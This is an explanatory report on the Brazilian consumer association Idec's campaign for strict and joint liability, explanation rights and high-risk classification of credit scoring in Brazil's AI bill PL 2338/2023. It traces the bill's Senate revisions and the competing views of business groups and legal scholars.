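# Idec's consumer-protection stance on Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

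## Idec, the Consumer Code and the bill's path through the Senate

PL 2338/2023 would create a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill on 3 May 2023. The Senate approved a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in March 2025. The bill places greater duties on those who supply or use riskier AI systems. It also gives rights to people affected by the systems' decisions and sets rules on civil liability for harm.

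Idec, the Instituto de Defesa de Consumidores, is a consumer association that has pressed since 2022 for strong protections in Brazil's AI law. Brazilians already have protection when a product they bought is dangerous, and Idec wants the same protection against harm from any AI system, including for people who bought nothing.

### A consumer association and its cases

Idec is a non-profit association founded in São Paulo in July 1987. Its members fund it, and it declares itself independent of companies, political parties and governments. In a letter to the Senate, Idec (2022) lists the Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which it now invokes against AI suppliers, among the laws it campaigned for. It signed the letter under an older name, Instituto Brasileiro de Defesa do Consumidor.

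Idec came to AI through consumer cases, including credit scoring, which gives each borrower a number that lenders use to judge the risk of a loan. Idec published a study of the practice, ran a campaign called Caixa Preta do Crédito ("credit's black box") and published a book in 2022. In a later submission to the Senate, Idec (2024) takes an example from Ramon Vilarino's chapter in that book. Scoring that used the first three digits of a consumer's postcode produced an 83% correlation with where non-white people live. Idec links the result to the algorithms of Serasa Experian, one of the country's main credit bureaus, and calls it the first public documentation of algorithmic racism in Brazilian credit. A correlation that high is good evidence that a neutral-looking input can stand in for race, but it doesn't show how much the digits changed any one person's score.

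The other main case concerned facial recognition. ViaQuatro, which runs line 4 of the São Paulo metro, used it on digital panels to target advertising, without telling passengers or asking their consent. The software also classified faces as male or female, which in Idec's view exposed trans and non-binary passengers to wrong and discriminatory results. Idec sued, and in May 2021 it announced a judgment against the company. The passengers had not chosen to use an AI system, and most could not have known that one was analysing their faces.

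Two smaller cases involved the same lack of information. Consumers International and Mozilla, with Idec's support, found that the dating app Tinder charged subscribers different prices for its paid plan, mainly according to age. Idec also prompted Senacon, the national consumer secretariat, to begin investigating pharmacy chains that asked customers for biometric data and taxpayer numbers. Idec complained that nobody could confirm whether AI helped set the chains' discounts.

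### The law Idec starts from

One example in Idec's 2022 letter is a smart lock that fails and lets an intruder into a house. The example illustrates how three liability rules differ. Where liability depends on fault, the householder must prove that the maker was careless, which may mean finding out what went wrong inside the lock's software. Under presumed fault, the court assumes the maker was at fault unless the maker proves otherwise, which a firm with good engineering records may be able to do. Under strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), the householder must still connect the loss to the lock, but the maker cannot avoid liability by proving it took care.

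Joint liability (*responsabilidade solidária*) determines who can be made to pay. The householder may claim the whole sum from any one of the responsible firms, such as the lock's manufacturer or the developer of its software, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. This matters most when many firms contribute to one product and an outsider cannot tell whose part failed.

Consumers in Brazil are already protected by strict and joint liability. Under Idec's reading of Articles 12 and 14 of the Consumer Code, this liability applies to everyone in the supply chain for harm from a defective product or service, and for inadequate information about its use and risks. A product or service is defective if it lacks the safety people expect of it. Idec includes developers of software and algorithms in the supply chain. This is a natural interpretation of the 1990 law, since a software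 fault can make the whole product unsafe.

Article 6 of the Code adds two rules that Idec relies on heavily. Item VIII provides for reversal of the burden of proof in the consumer's favour. This helps victims who, even under strict liability, may struggle to show that a system was defective because the company holds the evidence. Item III gives consumers a right to adequate and clear information on the characteristics, composition, quality, price and risks of what they buy. Idec infers from this right that companies should not use a system for decisions that affect consumers if nobody can explain those decisions. That is a large inference, and a supplier could reply that it meets the duty by disclosing that it uses a score and what data go into it, and that the Code nowhere requires an explanation of each result.

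The second statute is the general data protection law (LGPD). Under Article 20, people may request review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect their interests. They are also entitled to clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind the decision. But it is unclear whether "solely" covers decisions in which an employee has some part, and the current wording does not require a human to carry out the review. In 2022, Idec asked the Senate to require human review in the AI law, with wording close to the LGPD's original version.

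The two statutes leave gaps because the Code applies only to consumer relationships and Article 20 applies only when personal data is involved. For harm outside consumer relationships, Idec turns to Article 927 of the Civil Code, which imposes strict liability when an activity by its nature creates risk for the rights of others. Idec's proposal for the bill depends on whether all use of AI is such an activity.

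### From the jurists' commission to the Chamber

Idec first wrote to the Senate before PL 2338/2023 existed, when the Senate was considering PL 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies had already passed. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022), a network of 51 digital-rights and academic organisations, reproduces that bill's liability clause, under which rules for those who develop and operate AI should be based on fault unless another law provided otherwise. This was close to the worst available default for a consumer association.

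The Senate asked a commission of jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two other bills, PL 5.051/2019 and PL 872/2021, according to the commission's final report (Senado Federal, *Relatório Final*). The judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired its first meeting on 30 March 2022 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. The commission heard twelve panels over four days in April and May and took written contributions. It delivered its report on 6 December 2022, according to minutes from Senado Federal (2022). Pacheco's bill of May 2023 was based on that report.

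A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, then took over. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, dates its creation to 15 August 2023. The committee held ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November of that year and four more in July and September 2024. Meanwhile, Gomes had begun to rewrite the bill. A rapporteur may offer a full redraft, called a substitute text, and Gomes presented several versions. The first date below comes from committee minutes (Senado Federal, 2024), and the rest come from the bill's official log, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

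| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Gomes presents a preliminary text and invites suggestions until 8 May |
| 7 June 2024 | Gomes files a first report with a substitute text |
| 18 June 2024 | Gomes files a new report; senators ask for time to study it and approve further hearings |
| 4 July 2024 | Gomes reads out a revised version; five days later the committee puts off its decision |
| 28 November 2024 | Gomes reads out another revision |
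| 3 December 2024 | Gomes files a further revision; the committee postpones its meeting |
| 5 December 2024 | Gomes files the last revision and the committee approves it |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the substitute text, with a change of wording in Article 44 |
| 17 March 2025 | The Senate sends the bill to the Chamber of Deputies |

Amendments partly explain the number of versions. They were numbered up to 198 by the time the committee voted, and senators proposed another 45 for the floor. Fourteen of those 45 were withdrawn by their author, and the other 31 failed. Four senators voted against the bill on 10 December: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

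Idec's detailed comments of May 2024 respond to the preliminary text of 24 April, and Gomes put forward revisions on six later dates before the Senate voted. An objection that was sound in May may no longer have applied by December, and an article that Idec cites by number may have been renumbered.

### Idec's interventions

Idec made one written submission to each Senate committee. The first was letter 102/2022 to the jurists' commission, dated 30 June 2022. Its eighteen pages follow the commission's list of topics, with emphasis on civil liability and transparency. Idec criticized the fault-based liability rule in PL 21/2020 and proposed an article replacing it with strict and joint liability. It also objected that PL 21/2020 included no right to review of automated decisions, and asked for a ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance.

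Idec sent Gomes the second text on 8 May 2024, the last day for suggestions. It now had a draft to work from, and for most of its eleven points it proposed replacement wording, with deletions and additions marked. The list opens with demands for strict and joint liability for all AI systems and for the law to treat credit scoring as high-risk. Some of the other points, such as those on autonomous weapons and the social function of intellectual property, fall well outside ordinary consumer issues.

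Idec welcomed the new provisions on innovation, workers and copyright, but judged that the redraft had weakened consumer protection in several areas. On discrimination, it asked Gomes to restore Article 12 of Pacheco's original bill, which the redraft had removed. So by 2024 Idec was partly defending the jurists' work against the Senate's revision, though its position on liability went further than Pacheco's text.

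Nobody spoke for Idec at the hearings of either committee. It was not among the fifteen guests the chair announced for the first day, 28 April 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). The next day, one panel had consumption and marketing on its agenda. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 3ª Reunião Ordinária Remota da CJSUBIA* (2022) lists its six speakers, who came from business bodies, the online marketplace Mercado Livre, a hospital and a university. Consumer law was represented on 12 May, when Bruno Miragem of the consumer-law institute Brasilcon joined the panel on transparency and review, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 4ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial da CJSUBIA* (2022). The liability panel of 13 May had four lawyers, three of them from universities or a research institute, according to Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião Ordinária Semipresencial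 da CJSUBIA* (2022).

The CTIA's fourteen hearings followed the same pattern. On 26 October 2023 the committee discussed liability and the rights of affected people. Marcela Mattiuzzo spoke for Ibrac, an institute for the study of competition, consumer affairs and trade that had no part in Idec's campaign. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), she objects that the bill gave affected people the same rights whatever the risk of the system. In its submission the following May, Idec took nearly the opposite position, asking for transparency and explanation from every system regardless of risk. Senado Federal lists the banking federation Febraban and Google Brasil among the speakers on 3 July 2024, when the CTIA discussed the governance of high-risk systems. The rapporteur had received Idec's written request on credit scoring eight weeks earlier.

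Absence from these panels is weak evidence of a lack of influence, because rapporteurs also work from written proposals. The Senate debated the bill outside the two committees as well, for instance in the plenary session transcribed in Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024).

Other organisations made similar arguments of their own. Coalizão Direitos na Rede sent the jurists a contribution on the same day as Idec's letter, and its researcher Paula Guedes spoke before the CTIA on 2 July 2024. Like Idec, the coalition saw serious risks in the fault rule of PL 21/2020, but it based its argument on competition law. It argued that if pricing software coordinates prices across a market without an explicit human order, the company's managers can claim that they knew nothing and were not at fault.

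## Strict and joint liability for harm caused by AI

Idec's first objection to the text of 24 April 2024 was that Article 32 made liability depend on a system's level of risk. The article began by requiring any supplier or operator whose AI system caused harm to compensate for it in full, however autonomous the system was. Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems, or of the "excessive risk" systems that the bill prohibits, were strictly liable, but only for their own part in the harm. For all other systems, the article presumed fault and reversed the burden of proof in the victim's favour.

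This two-tier rule came from the jurists' commission. In *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, the law professor Mulholland (2026) quotes Article 27 of the commission's draft, which has nearly identical wording.

### Idec's redraft

Idec replaced the two tiers with one rule. Its version keeps the general duty of full compensation and adds that the supplier or operator is liable "objetivamente e solidariamente" (strictly and jointly), subject to the Consumer Code and the Civil Code. In Idec's document, which marks deletions by striking words out, the two old paragraphs on risk appear after the new sentence. Idec must have meant to delete both, because presumed fault for some systems is incompatible with strict liability for all of them, and a firm that owes only its own share is not jointly liable.

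Idec's 2024 redraft was firmer than its 2022 proposal, which copied the structure of the fault-based clause in PL 21/2020. The 2022 proposal kept that clause's words "salvo disposição em contrário" ("unless otherwise provided"), so other laws could have made exceptions. The redraft removed the exception and placed the duty directly on suppliers and operators. Much of the reasoning is the same in both documents, sometimes word for word, and the proposed article in both miscites the Consumer Code as Law 8,708 instead of 8,078.

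### Idec's reasons

Idec considers it beyond doubt that the Code's strict liability applies in consumer relationships, so its argument matters most for people harmed outside them. The argument begins with unequal information, since a chain of firms holds the data, software and records, and the person harmed usually cannot tell which firm did what. Idec sees a citizen dealing with the state or with risky commercial practices as vulnerable in much the same way as a consumer.

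Under a fault rule, victims would have to understand how an AI system failed before they could prove who had been careless. A security failure may come from poor or missing data, weak information security or what the system learned in training. Idec's 2022 letter gives the examples of a self-driving car that fails to recognise an object and runs someone over, and of hacked smart toys that put children in danger. The pedestrian has no contract with the car's maker and no access to its records. The child's parents would have to find out whether the toy's security was unusually poor or whether the attacker would have got into any toy.

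The April text seemed to address this difficulty by reversing the burden of proof for lower-risk systems. Idec called that insufficient because detecting a defect or tracing fault through a complex chain is still extremely hard, even for the courts. This argument is unconvincing as stated, since a reversed burden moves those difficulties onto the firm. A better argument is that, under presumed fault, the firm can win by producing test reports and internal procedures that show care, and a court that cannot examine the system has little evidence to weigh against them. Strict liability would hold the firm responsible even if those records showed it had taken care.

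Victims must still prove part of their case under strict liability, so Idec also wants to reverse the burden of proof under Article 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure.

Idec also argues that fault-based liability gives firms less reason to monitor the quality of their products, which makes the market less safe. Public authorities would also struggle to prove fault, because developers hold most of the evidence. Presumed fault rewards some monitoring, since a firm can defend itself with good records. Strict liability gives firms a stronger incentive, because they also save money by preventing harm that ordinary care would have missed. Idec does not estimate the size of this effect.

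Idec bases its case for strict liability on the rule on risky activities in Article 927 of the Civil Code. In 2022 it argued that all use of AI qualifies as risky because many firms take part, machine learning makes the results unpredictable, and the effects may be unknown or discriminatory. These reasons fit self-driving cars much better than spelling checkers, which Gomes (2024) lists with antivirus programs and spam filters among the uses of AI that carry no significant risk. Idec could reply that strict liability for harmless systems would cost little because they seldom lead to claims. That is a fair argument for a new rule, but it doesn't show that Article 927 already covers every system.

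Idec's constitutional argument is narrower but stronger. Article 37, §6 of the Constitution makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, strictly liable for harm their agents cause to others. Idec called presumed fault "flagrantly unconstitutional" in these cases, and an ordinary law cannot lower a constitutional standard. The rule would protect someone harmed by an AI system used by a city government or a company running a metro line, but not someone harmed by a private employer's system.

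### The articles the Senate approved

Gomes dropped the two tiers in June 2024, a month after Idec's submission, but did not adopt Idec's rule. The new text applied the general rules of the Civil Code and the Consumer Code to AI. Gomes argued that much AI is already part of everyday life and that the two codes had proved adequate in practice. In the report, he thanked Idec in a long list of contributors but did not discuss its proposal on liability.

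The version the Senate approved in December has five articles on liability, which Mulholland quotes or summarises. Under Article 35, liability for harm in consumer relationships "remains subject" to the Consumer Code. Under Article 36, liability for other harm remains subject to the Civil Code and special laws. To decide which kind of liability applies, the court must consider the system's autonomy and level of risk, and whether the parties already have a liability regime of their own.

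Under Article 37, the judge "shall reverse the burden of proof" when the victim is *hipossuficiente*, meaning too weak to produce the evidence, or when the way the system works makes it excessively burdensome to prove the requirements of liability. Article 38 keeps firms liable for harm they cause while testing systems under a regulator's supervision, and Article 39 preserves the liability rules in special laws.

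The wording changed between June and December, partly in victims' favour. The June text let judges reverse the burden of proof when it was difficult to prove a causal link between human action and the harm. The approved text requires them to reverse it once its conditions are met, and covers difficulty in proving any requirement of liability. But the approved Article 36 omits two parts of the June text that would have helped Idec's case. One made the impact on affected people a criterion for choosing the liability regime. The other directed judges applying Article 927 to assess whether the system was high-risk under the AI law.

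| Question | April 2024 text | Idec's redraft | Approved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a high-risk system | Strict liability | Strict liability | Consumer Code for consumers; otherwise the court chooses under the Civil Code and special laws |
| Harm from another system | Presumed fault | Strict liability | Same as above |
| Several firms involved | With high-risk systems, each pays for its own part | Each can be made to pay the whole | Depends on the code or law that applies |
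| System's autonomy | Does not affect the duty to compensate | Does not affect the duty to compensate | Helps determine the kind of liability |
| Burden of proof | Reversed for lower-risk systems | Reversed under general procedural law | Reversed if the victim is too weak or proof too burdensome |

Idec kept strict and joint liability for consumers, which they already had under existing law, and gained a binding rule on the burden of proof that also covers non-consumers. But non-consumers ended up with less protection than under the April rule, which Idec had criticised. They lost guaranteed strict liability for high-risk systems and the automatic presumption of fault for other systems.

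The last revision brought back a phrase from the old Article 32. The minutes in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) record that Gomes added "na medida de sua participação" ("to the extent of its participation") to Article 32. By then Article 32 dealt with cooperation between firms, so the addition does not limit what any of them owes a victim.

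### A blocked account and a rejected application

Suppose a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks a customer's account for a week, and she misses a rent payment. Read alone, the April text would have made the bank strictly liable only if the detector was high-risk. Otherwise, the bank could have avoided liability by proving that it had chosen and tested the software with care. The jurists' draft prevented this with a separate article that left consumer relationships to the Consumer Code, and Idec also thought the Code would apply. The bank would therefore probably have been strictly liable whether or not the detector was high-risk.

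Idec's redraft would have settled this and let her claim the whole loss from either the bank or the software's supplier. Article 35 of the approved text applies the Code, which would give much the same result if the court agrees with Idec that software developers are part of the supply chain. She must still show that the block caused the missed payment and that the service was defective. The bank might argue that some false alarms are unavoidable if accounts are to be secure. That defence is more plausible for a one-hour block than for a week-long one. The Code also lets the judge shift the burden of proof to the bank.

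The choice of text matters far more to a job applicant. Suppose a company's screening tool fails to read her qualifications and rejects her. She bought nothing from the company or the tool's developer, so she is not a consumer. Under the April text, if the tool was high-risk, both firms were strictly liable, but each only for its own part in the harm. She might have had to sue both and argue about how much each had contributed. If the tool was not high-risk, the company could have defended itself with evidence that it had tested the tool and supervised its use.

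Under Idec's wording, the applicant could have claimed full compensation from either firm, and neither could have avoided liability by showing that it had taken care. She would still have had to prove a loss, which is difficult because a correct reading of her application might only have led to an interview.

Under the approved text, the parties would first dispute which kind of liability applies. If the court finds that the screening creates risk by its nature, liability is strict under Article 927. If not, liability depends on fault. The company and the developer hold almost all the evidence, so the applicant would have a good claim to a reversed burden of proof under Article 37. She could then reach much the same position as under presumed fault, though only after a dispute she would have avoided under the April text. If she had applied to a city government instead, the Constitution would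 make the city's liability strict under any of the three texts.

### Mulholland's criticism

Mulholland thinks that the approved articles mostly state the obvious, since the two codes would apply without them. She objects that judges will have to work out the standards for AI case by case and may issue conflicting decisions. The applicant's case supports this objection, because two courts could weigh the tool's autonomy and risk differently and reach opposite results. She welcomes Article 37 but finds it incomplete because it gives no criteria for deciding when an opaque system makes proof too burdensome. Victims who can pay for technical experts may be better placed to use it.

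She prefers to start from the jurists' two-tier rule, so her criticism does not amount to support for Idec. She values the rule partly because strict liability for high-risk systems would have given firms a reason to assess risks, document decisions and take precautions before any harm occurred. A change during the Senate's revision of the bill strengthens her argument. According to Senado Federal, the preliminary assessment of a system's risk had gone from an obligation to a good practice by the committee's vote on 5 December 2024. A judge applying Article 36 may therefore have to decide how risky a system was without an assessment made when the firm put it into use.

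Mulholland and Idec also disagree about cases involving several firms. She approves of the jurists' attempt to match each firm's liability to its share of the harm, since developers, infrastructure suppliers and operators may all have contributed. Under Idec's joint liability, the firms would have to work out those shares instead of the victim. For someone like the job applicant, who can identify only the company that rejected her, Idec's solution is clearly better.

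Mulholland raises a problem with causation that Idec's redraft would not have solved. One of her examples is the August 2025 suit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. Some of their claims rest on strict liability, but they must still link the chatbot's replies to his death. This is hard to prove because a generative system's output is partly random and a human decision came between that output and the harm. Mulholland suggests that courts could presume causation when a risky activity is followed by the kind of harm it typically causes. This would help many victims, but it could also make firms pay for harm that would have happened anyway.

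She also suggests that the change of approach served economic interests opposed to stricter liability. Her evidence is the content of the articles, which fits her explanation but also fits Gomes's stated view that the codes were adequate. Her comparison with the European Union's AI Act is weaker, because the Act uses its risk classes to set regulatory duties, not to decide who pays compensation. The Brazilian bill also keeps risk classes to set regulatory duties.

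### Objections from business

Twenty-four business associations, including those of software companies, start-ups and shopping centres, told the committee that Article 32 was too strict five days before Idec told Gomes that it was too lenient. In Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024), they warned that the two-tier rule could discourage investment or lead firms to build the cost of the risk into their products. They argued that the Civil Code and the Consumer Code already provided for strict liability where it was needed, and that supervised self-regulation could define the care that firms owe. The rapporteur's choice in June was close to what they had asked for.

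Idec starts from a similar premise, having written in 2022 and 2024 that Brazilian law already offers adequate answers and that only the technology is new. Idec and the associations disagree about how much Article 927 covers. If it covers most harmful uses of AI, writing strict liability into the bill adds little to firms' costs. If it doesn't, people outside consumer relationships have less protection than the associations imply. The associations have a stronger case against Idec's demand to include every system, which would stop courts from distinguishing a dangerous use from a trivial one. Not all of industry finds existing law sufficient. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, regards the lack of a specific AI law as a source of legal uncertainty.

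An opinion article by the lawyer Priscila Ferreira, published on 26 May in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), also raises the cost to small firms. Ferreira writes that the bill makes developers and operators strictly and jointly liable, so a small retailer who only hires an AI tool could be treated like the company that trained it. This accurately describes Idec's redraft, but in the text the Senate approved, strict and joint liability apply only if another law provides for them. A retailer whose tool harms a customer already faces such liability under the Consumer Code. The article also gives a cost of €50,000 to €500,000 for a smaller European firm with a high-risk system, but that is the cost of complying with the AI Act and does not include compensation.

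The objection about retailers is a serious one for Idec's proposal. A shop that hires a chatbot may know as little about the underlying model as its customers do, so Idec's argument from unequal information applies to the shop as well. Idec uses the word *aplicadores* for the vulnerable users it wants to protect, but in Gomes's June text the word covers organisations with their own governance programmes. The best reply is that someone must bear the risk of not knowing which firm failed, and the shop chose its supplier, could negotiate the contract and can seek repayment from the developer, while the victim could do none of this. This reply is much weaker when the developer is insolvent or out of reach abroad, because a small firm may then have to bear the whole loss.

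Courts can already reject the defence that a business merely used someone else's tool. Mulholland describes a case in which a professional announcer sued a shopping centre's association of shopkeepers, alleging that an advertising campaign made with Microsoft Azure had used his voice without permission. The first judge dismissed the claim on the ground that AI had generated the voice. In October 2024 the São Paulo appeal court overturned that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It held that using a commercial AI tool does not remove the user's duty of care. The court relied on general principles of care, so the case shows that users can be liable under existing law, but not that their liability is strict.

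Developers worry that they will have to pay when clients misuse their systems. Under the Consumer Code, which Idec's redraft refers to, a supplier is not liable if it proves the harm was entirely the fault of the consumer or a third party. A developer whose client ignored clear limits on a tool could use this defence. The defence would fail if poor instructions or a design fault had contributed to the harm, and the developer might then have to pay the full amount and recover part of it from the client.

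On 5 December 2024, Gomes rejected Senate amendments under which changing a system's purpose would not, by itself, have changed a firm's role under the law. His reason was that a new purpose can change the level of risk. A client that repurposes a marketing tool to screen job applicants may therefore take on new duties, and a court would have more reason to hold it responsible for the harm.

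## Rights of affected people, high-risk systems and impact assessments

Liability helps people only after an AI system has harmed them, so Idec also wanted rights they could use earlier. These were the rights to know that a system was assessing them, to learn why it reached a result and to have a person check that result. Pacheco's 2023 bill gave such rights to people affected by any AI system. The Senate limited most of them to high-risk systems, which made the list of high-risk uses far more important. The list does not include credit scoring, the use Idec had studied most closely.

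In *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes presented a nearly final text on 3 December 2024 and explained his changes. The Senate's log shows only one further accepted amendment, on 5 December, and new wording for Article 44 on the floor, so the 3 December text is close to what the Senate approved.

### Whom the rights protect

Idec uses the word *aplicadores* for the people it wants to protect, but in the bill the word means nearly the opposite. Article 4 of the December text defines an *aplicador* as a person or organisation that employs an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, and includes it among the "AI agents" who owe duties to others. When a bank scores a borrower, the bank is the *aplicador*. Read literally, Idec's request that *aplicadores* receive explanations would entitle the bank to an explanation of the system it uses. The articles Idec wanted to restore avoid this problem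 because they refer to "affected people".

The bill defines an affected person as anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact. Senator Esperidião Amin, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, proposed limiting the term to people who suffer serious harm as a direct result of a system. People might then have had to prove serious harm before they could get an explanation of what the system had done. The Senate adopted none of the floor amendments, so the bill kept its broader definition.

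### Information, explanation and human review

Pacheco's bill, as published by Senado Federal, gave people a right to information before they signed a contract or used a system. The information had to cover the system's purpose and likely consequences, the role of humans in the decision, the categories of personal data and the safeguards against discrimination. On request, the firm also had to explain a particular result, including the main factors and, where appropriate, the weight each criterion had in that person's case. It had fifteen days to do so and could extend this once. People could contest a decision and ask for human review if the decision had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. These rights applied regardless of the system's risk category.

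Idec objected that the April 2024 text limited the stronger protections to high-risk systems or systems with relevant legal effects. People's rights would depend on how those terms were later interpreted, a condition that the LGPD and the Consumer Code do not impose. Idec asked Gomes to restore the right to explanation and proposed an article on information that repeats Pacheco's almost word for word. It also recommended extending human supervision and the right to contest decisions to all systems, but drafted no article for either.

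Idec wanted people to know that a system exists and how it works, mainly so that they could check its decisions and have errors corrected. It accepted that trade secrets could protect a system's full code, as long as firms published their basic decision criteria.

The Senate divided the rights into two groups. Article 5 applies to every system and gives people rights to information about their interactions with AI, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) quotes the approved version of this article. For high-risk systems, Article 6 adds the rights to an explanation, to contest decisions and to human review. Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides on the approved text, shows the same division.

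The rights also became weaker. The right to information lost the word "prior" and the list of what a firm must disclose, so an icon telling people they are dealing with AI may now be enough. For high-risk systems, an explanation must be "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" and respect trade secrets, but the text no longer lists the factors an explanation must cover. The fifteen-day limit became a "reasonable" period, and the regulator may consider the firm's size when setting deadlines.

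Pacheco's bill required a human to make the final decision where the effects could be irreversible or endanger life. The December text replaces this with a duty of human supervision for high-risk systems. Firms may use other effective measures instead if they can prove that supervision is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

One reasonable objection to Idec's demand for the same rights everywhere is that a firm would have to be ready to explain every film recommendation and every email its spam filter blocked, at some cost and with little benefit. But the Senate could have excluded trivial cases without relying on a list of uses. Pacheco's test for the rights to contest a decision and have a human review it depended on the decision's effect on the person, so it would have covered serious decisions by unlisted systems. Idec also criticised that kind of threshold, but it would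 have served consumers better than the Senate's.

### Discrimination and the old Article 12

Article 12 of Pacheco's bill prohibited the use of AI systems that could lead to direct or indirect discrimination. It covered disproportionate effects linked to characteristics such as race, gender, age and social class, and disadvantages from apparently neutral criteria. A firm could still treat people differently if it could show reasonable and legitimate grounds. Gomes's April text dropped this article and left a single item in Article 8, which Idec called a timid substitute.

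Idec wanted the whole deleted article restored. It argued that a firm should stop using a system if the firm could not correct a discriminatory bias, or if the system was too opaque for anyone to check for one. It also wrote that the article gave rise to duties of transparency, explanation and auditing. The article contains no such duties. A firm would need to test its system to be confident that it was obeying the prohibition, but the article would not require it to commission an audit.

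Article 5 of the December text restores the right of people affected by any system to the correction of unlawful or abusive bias, direct or indirect, but the text does not restore the prohibition. Its definition of indirect discrimination is less favourable to them than the one in Pacheco's 2023 bill, which treated a neutral criterion that disadvantaged a group as discriminatory unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. Under the December definition, the criterion must itself be abusive or unlawful. A firm could therefore argue that the complainant has to show the abuse, although Article 37 may reverse the burden of proof in a claim for compensation.

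Idec got one change it had requested to this definition. The April wording covered disadvantages to people in a specific group, and Idec pointed out that a firm or public body might also single out one person, for instance to persecute them. The December definition refers to an affected "person or groups". Only part of the idea of withdrawing a biased system remains. Public bodies and companies that run public services must stop using a high-risk system if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks found in its impact assessment.

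### Credit scoring and the Serasa Experian case

Idec illustrates indirect discrimination with the Serasa Experian scoring described in Ramon Vilarino's chapter. The first three digits of a Brazilian postcode identify an area, and areas differ in their racial make-up. If people in some areas have repaid less often, a scoring model that uses these digits can lower the score of everyone who lives there. Two borrowers with the same income and repayment record may then receive different scores because of their addresses. Scores will tend to differ by race even if the model has no information about race.

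Idec's summary of the 83% correlation leaves out the sample and whether Vilarino compared the distribution of non-white residents with the scores or with the weight the model gave each area. Only a comparison with the scores would show directly who gets worse ones. Idec also quotes Bianca Kremer, another contributor to the same book, who calls judging someone by the characteristics of their group "statistical discrimination".

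Pacheco's bill classed as high-risk any system that assesses people's capacity to take on debt or sets their credit rating, but the April 2024 text omitted these systems. Idec asked Gomes to add "credit scoring systems" to Article 15, arguing that they are opaque and can cause serious material or moral harm, especially to vulnerable groups.

Gomes did not add them. Article 14 of the December text has twelve high-risk categories, including recruitment, student selection, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and border control. One covers systems that decide access to essential public and private services, and a borrower could argue that credit is such a service. The bill's history makes that argument difficult, because Pacheco's list had an almost identical category for essential services and a separate one for credit. A court could reasonably infer that the essential services category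 was never meant to include credit.

Regulators could still add credit scoring later. A system needs to meet only one of the criteria in Article 15, which include a high potential for material harm or unlawful bias, a significant effect on vulnerable groups and a lack of transparency. There is a good case that credit scoring meets all three. But regulators must first allow public participation and study the likely effects of the new rule. The authority for each sector takes the lead in its own market, so borrowers would have to wait for financial regulators to act.

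If a bank refused a borrower a loan partly because of her postcode, Pacheco's bill would have let her ask which data counted against her and how much weight they had, contest the inference about her area and request human review. The December text gives her a right to know that she is dealing with AI and a right not to suffer unlawful discrimination, but no right to the explanation that might reveal such discrimination. She would have to rely on the Consumer Code and Article 20 of the LGPD, whose limits led Idec to seek a new law.

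### Impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment might uncover the postcode problem before any borrower complains. The firm examines how a system could affect people's fundamental rights and records what it will do to prevent harm. Both versions of the bill require these assessments for high-risk systems, but the December version gives firms and regulators more freedom.

| Question | Bill of May 2023 | Text of December 2024 |
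|---|---|---|
| Who must make one? | Suppliers and operators, if a preliminary assessment finds the system high-risk | The developer or *aplicador* that puts the system on the market, according to its role, if the system or its use is high-risk |
| Who does the work? | Qualified professionals with functional independence; the regulator may require outsiders | No equivalent rule |
| When? | Throughout the system's life, with periodic updates | Before release and throughout the system's life, with updates at least after significant changes |
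| What must it contain? | Nine items, including the likelihood and severity of harm, tests for discriminatory effects and the remaining risk | Risks and benefits for fundamental rights, measures to reduce the risks and how well they work |
| Does the public take part? | Yes, in updates | Only where regulators require it |
| What does the firm publish? | Conclusions, including the system's purpose, the remaining risk and the measures to reduce it, but no trade secrets | Conclusions, subject to trade secrets and later regulation |

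Pacheco's bill also had a precautionary rule that required assessments to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence if a system could cause irreversible harm. The December text has no such rule, but Article 44 provides for a public database of the public parts of the assessments.

The change to the preliminary assessment, the short self-assessment a firm uses to classify its system, may matter more. Only general-purpose and generative systems still need one, though a voluntary assessment of another system can count in the firm's favour. Gomes wrote that he had considerably relaxed the rules on both kinds of assessment out of respect for economic freedom. He partly accepted ten amendments to remove what he considered excessive requirements for impact assessments. He rejected an amendment, described in his November report, that would have deleted the rules on preliminary assessment altogether.

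The duty to make a full assessment is firmer than before in one respect, because it applies to any high-risk system, however the firm classifies it. But a firm that never classifies its system may not notice the duty, and the regulator may not either. Affected people would have the same difficulty with their right to an explanation, which depends on the same classification. Regulators can reclassify a system or order an assessment, but they first need a reason to look at it.

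In its eleven points of May 2024, Idec asked for audits to detect discrimination and to hold firms to account when nobody can explain a system's result. None of the points concerns impact assessments. An audit is usually done by someone outside the firm, whereas firms normally carry out their own impact assessments. Pacheco's rule on independent professionals would have narrowed that difference. The December text makes auditability a general principle and lets regulators accredit outside bodies to check compliance, but it imposes no general duty to use them.

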